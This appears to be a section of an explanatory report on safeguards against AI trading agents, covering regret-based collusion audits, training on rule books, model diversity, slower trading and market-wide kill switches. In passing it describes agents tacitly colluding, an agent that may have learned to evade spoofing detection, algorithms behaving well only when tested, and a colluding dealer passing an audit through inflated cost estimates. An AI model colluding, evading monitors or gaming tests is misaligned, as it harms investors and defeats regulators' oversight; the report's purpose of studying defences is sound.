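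John Lothian News reports that industry participants at another CFTC session proposed replacing manual audits with mathematical proofs that code is correct. This could work well for the software that checks orders against a limit, because a programmer can state exactly what it should do. Such proofs are much less useful for an agent's strategy, because nobody has defined "not colluding" precisely enough for a proof.

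The UK's FCA said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including its market abuse rules and a requirement for firms to certify that anyone who approves a trading algorithm is fit for the job. The certification requirement gives the FCA a person to question when an agent misbehaves, which is part of what Selig was asking for, but it does not make silent coordination between two firms an offence.

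### Proposed safeguards

Most of the proposals for closing these gaps have been tested only in simulations, if at all.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion audits | Simulated sellers of goods (Hartline and colleagues) | Firms must log data and may have to try unwanted prices |
| Training on the rule book | No direct test; Byrd penalised suspicious orders in training | Lower profit for the firm |
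| Varied models | Simulations (Kohli; Keppo and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Varied risk rules and slower trading | Simulation (Kohli) | None measurable for clients |
| Limits on total exposure across firms | No test on colluding agents | Not measured |
| A kill switch for all agents | No test; halts of the whole market are the nearest example | Would also remove market makers' quotes |

### Auditing for missed profit

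Hartline and colleagues' audit does not require proof of an agreement. For each price a seller charged, the auditor estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by charging another price on those occasions, given what its rivals actually did. Regret is low for a competing seller but high for a cartel member, because the cartel member could have undercut the others.

Suppose a dealer charges 10 cents a share above its cost and wins half of the orders, so it earns 5 cents per order on average. At 7 cents it would win nine in ten and earn 6.3 cents. The difference, 1.3 cents per order, is its regret, and if that persists, the dealer fails the audit. Because the calculation holds the rivals' quotes fixed, it leaves out any price war the lower price might have started. The audit can therefore catch both a dealer that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation and one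 that never learned to undercut. A forced-deviation test can tell them apart, but it needs a copy of the market, while the audit needs only one firm's data.

Hartline and colleagues prefer this to reading an agent's code, since a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. They also distrust laboratory tests, because an algorithm might behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

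The auditor has to know what would have happened at other prices. The 2024 version therefore required sellers to try every price occasionally. The 2025 version drops that requirement and has the auditor make the least favourable assumption that fits the data. If the dealer had never tried 7 cents, for example, the auditor might assume this price would have won every order.

Estimating the dealer's costs is a more serious difficulty. If the dealer's true cost were 3.25 cents higher than the auditor thought, both prices would earn it 3.4 cents per order and its regret would be zero. A colluding dealer can therefore pass if the auditor accepts an inflated cost. In the 2025 simulations, Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the assumed range of costs was narrow but passed when it was too wide. Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators would also have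 to investigate which costs are reasonable. For a market maker, that means estimating losses to better-informed customers, which depend on who is trading and change from day to day.

Noise is another obstacle in financial markets. If the dealer quotes 7 cents one time in twenty and always earns exactly its margin on a sale, the auditor needs about 270 quotes to distinguish the 1.3-cent gain from chance. If the share price typically moves by 50 cents before the dealer can close its position, the auditor needs about 110,000. A dealer might produce that many quotes in days for a heavily traded share, but never for a rarely traded bond.

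*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes that regulators gather evidence by testing what each frozen pricing algorithm would do in every market state, then mapping how one state leads to the next. Two of the method's measures tracked collusion more closely when the agents valued future profits more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator that penalises language-model sellers for keeping prices above the Nash level. The penalties shrank as prices fell back towards that level, but a real regulator would not know what it was.

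Tran and Yu warn that market outcomes alone can neither prove collusion nor rule it out. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditing each agent's prices separately can miss coordination between them.

### Rule books and varied models

Nobody appears to have tested Hall's proposal to train trading agents on the regulators' rule book. Even perfect training would not stop the two agents in the opening example from colluding, because US law allows them to hold back without an agreement. To prevent this, a firm would have to train its agent to a stricter standard than the law and give up the extra profit. The approach is more promising for preventing spoofing, which the rules clearly forbid, although an agent may learn only to evade detection, as Byrd's may have done.

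The evidence that using varied models works as a safeguard is mixed. Differences between agents lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, but a wider choice of providers did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulations.

Xu and colleagues measured how similarly language models bid in auctions, after accounting for the details of the order. Across twenty models, the correlation was 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. By the earlier diversification formula, any number of agents with a correlation of 0.053 are no more varied than 19 independent bidders. Making the models' answers more random reduced the correlation, which would be an easy remedy. But Kohli found that adding noise to the agents' views backfired in the simulated stock market, so making agents less similar does not guarantee smaller crashes.

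### Changing how agents trade

The best results so far come from changing the agents' risk rules and the speed of their trades. Kohli combined different risk thresholds for different clients, trades spread over several days, and a circuit breaker that responds to the agents' combined trading. In the worst 1 percent of cases, these measures together reduced the market fall that agents caused by 63 percent. Clients also did slightly better, by the equivalent of 0.36 percent a year.

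In the replay of the 2020 crash, a package of such measures cut the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5. That estimate comes from only three runs, and the margin of error is as large as the estimate. The best measure depends on the agents' rules. Varying the thresholds worked best for agents that sell when volatility rises, and slower trading worked best for those that sell after a loss. Kohli's own simplified theory had predicted the reverse, which is a good reason to test such measures before making them compulsory.

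Clients and their advisers may not adopt slower trading voluntarily. Everyone benefits if all agents sell slowly, but each client does better by selling before the others. The two execution agents with 100 shares each face the same incentive.

These measures address herding, not wide spreads, for which the evidence on tick sizes and hidden quotes points to no clear remedy.

### Limits and switches for the whole market

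A limit on total exposure would add up positions across firms. US futures law already does this for some traders by counting the positions of people acting under an "expressed or implied agreement" as if one person held them. Two agents that learned to build a bubble together without communicating would probably escape this rule because they had no agreement, which is also why they escape antitrust law.

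A regulator could instead monitor the trading of all agents, whether or not they had agreed on anything. Kohli proposes a warning index based on public prices and the agents' total buying and selling. Platforms could calculate the total without revealing their own figures by adding random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Across 240 simulated economies, the index's value in the first half of each simulation explained 56 percent of the variation in how severe agent-driven falls were in the second half, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The index has not been tested on real data, and it measures the danger of joint selling, not of collusion.

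Breeden's suggestion of something like a kill switch for the whole market is also untested for agents. One danger is that agents could learn to rush to sell before prices reach the next threshold for a halt. Many observers blamed traders for doing this when China's new circuit breaker closed the market early on two of its first four days in January 2016. Regulators then suspended the breaker, which had paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after 7 percent.

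How the switch handles an agent's positions would matter as much as when somebody uses it, because selling them could deepen a crash, as the simulated stop-losses usually did. A switch that cancelled every agent's orders would also withdraw automated market makers' quotes just when other investors needed someone to trade with. Somebody would have to notice a reason to use the switch, which is unlikely if two agents have only kept a spread a few cents too wide.
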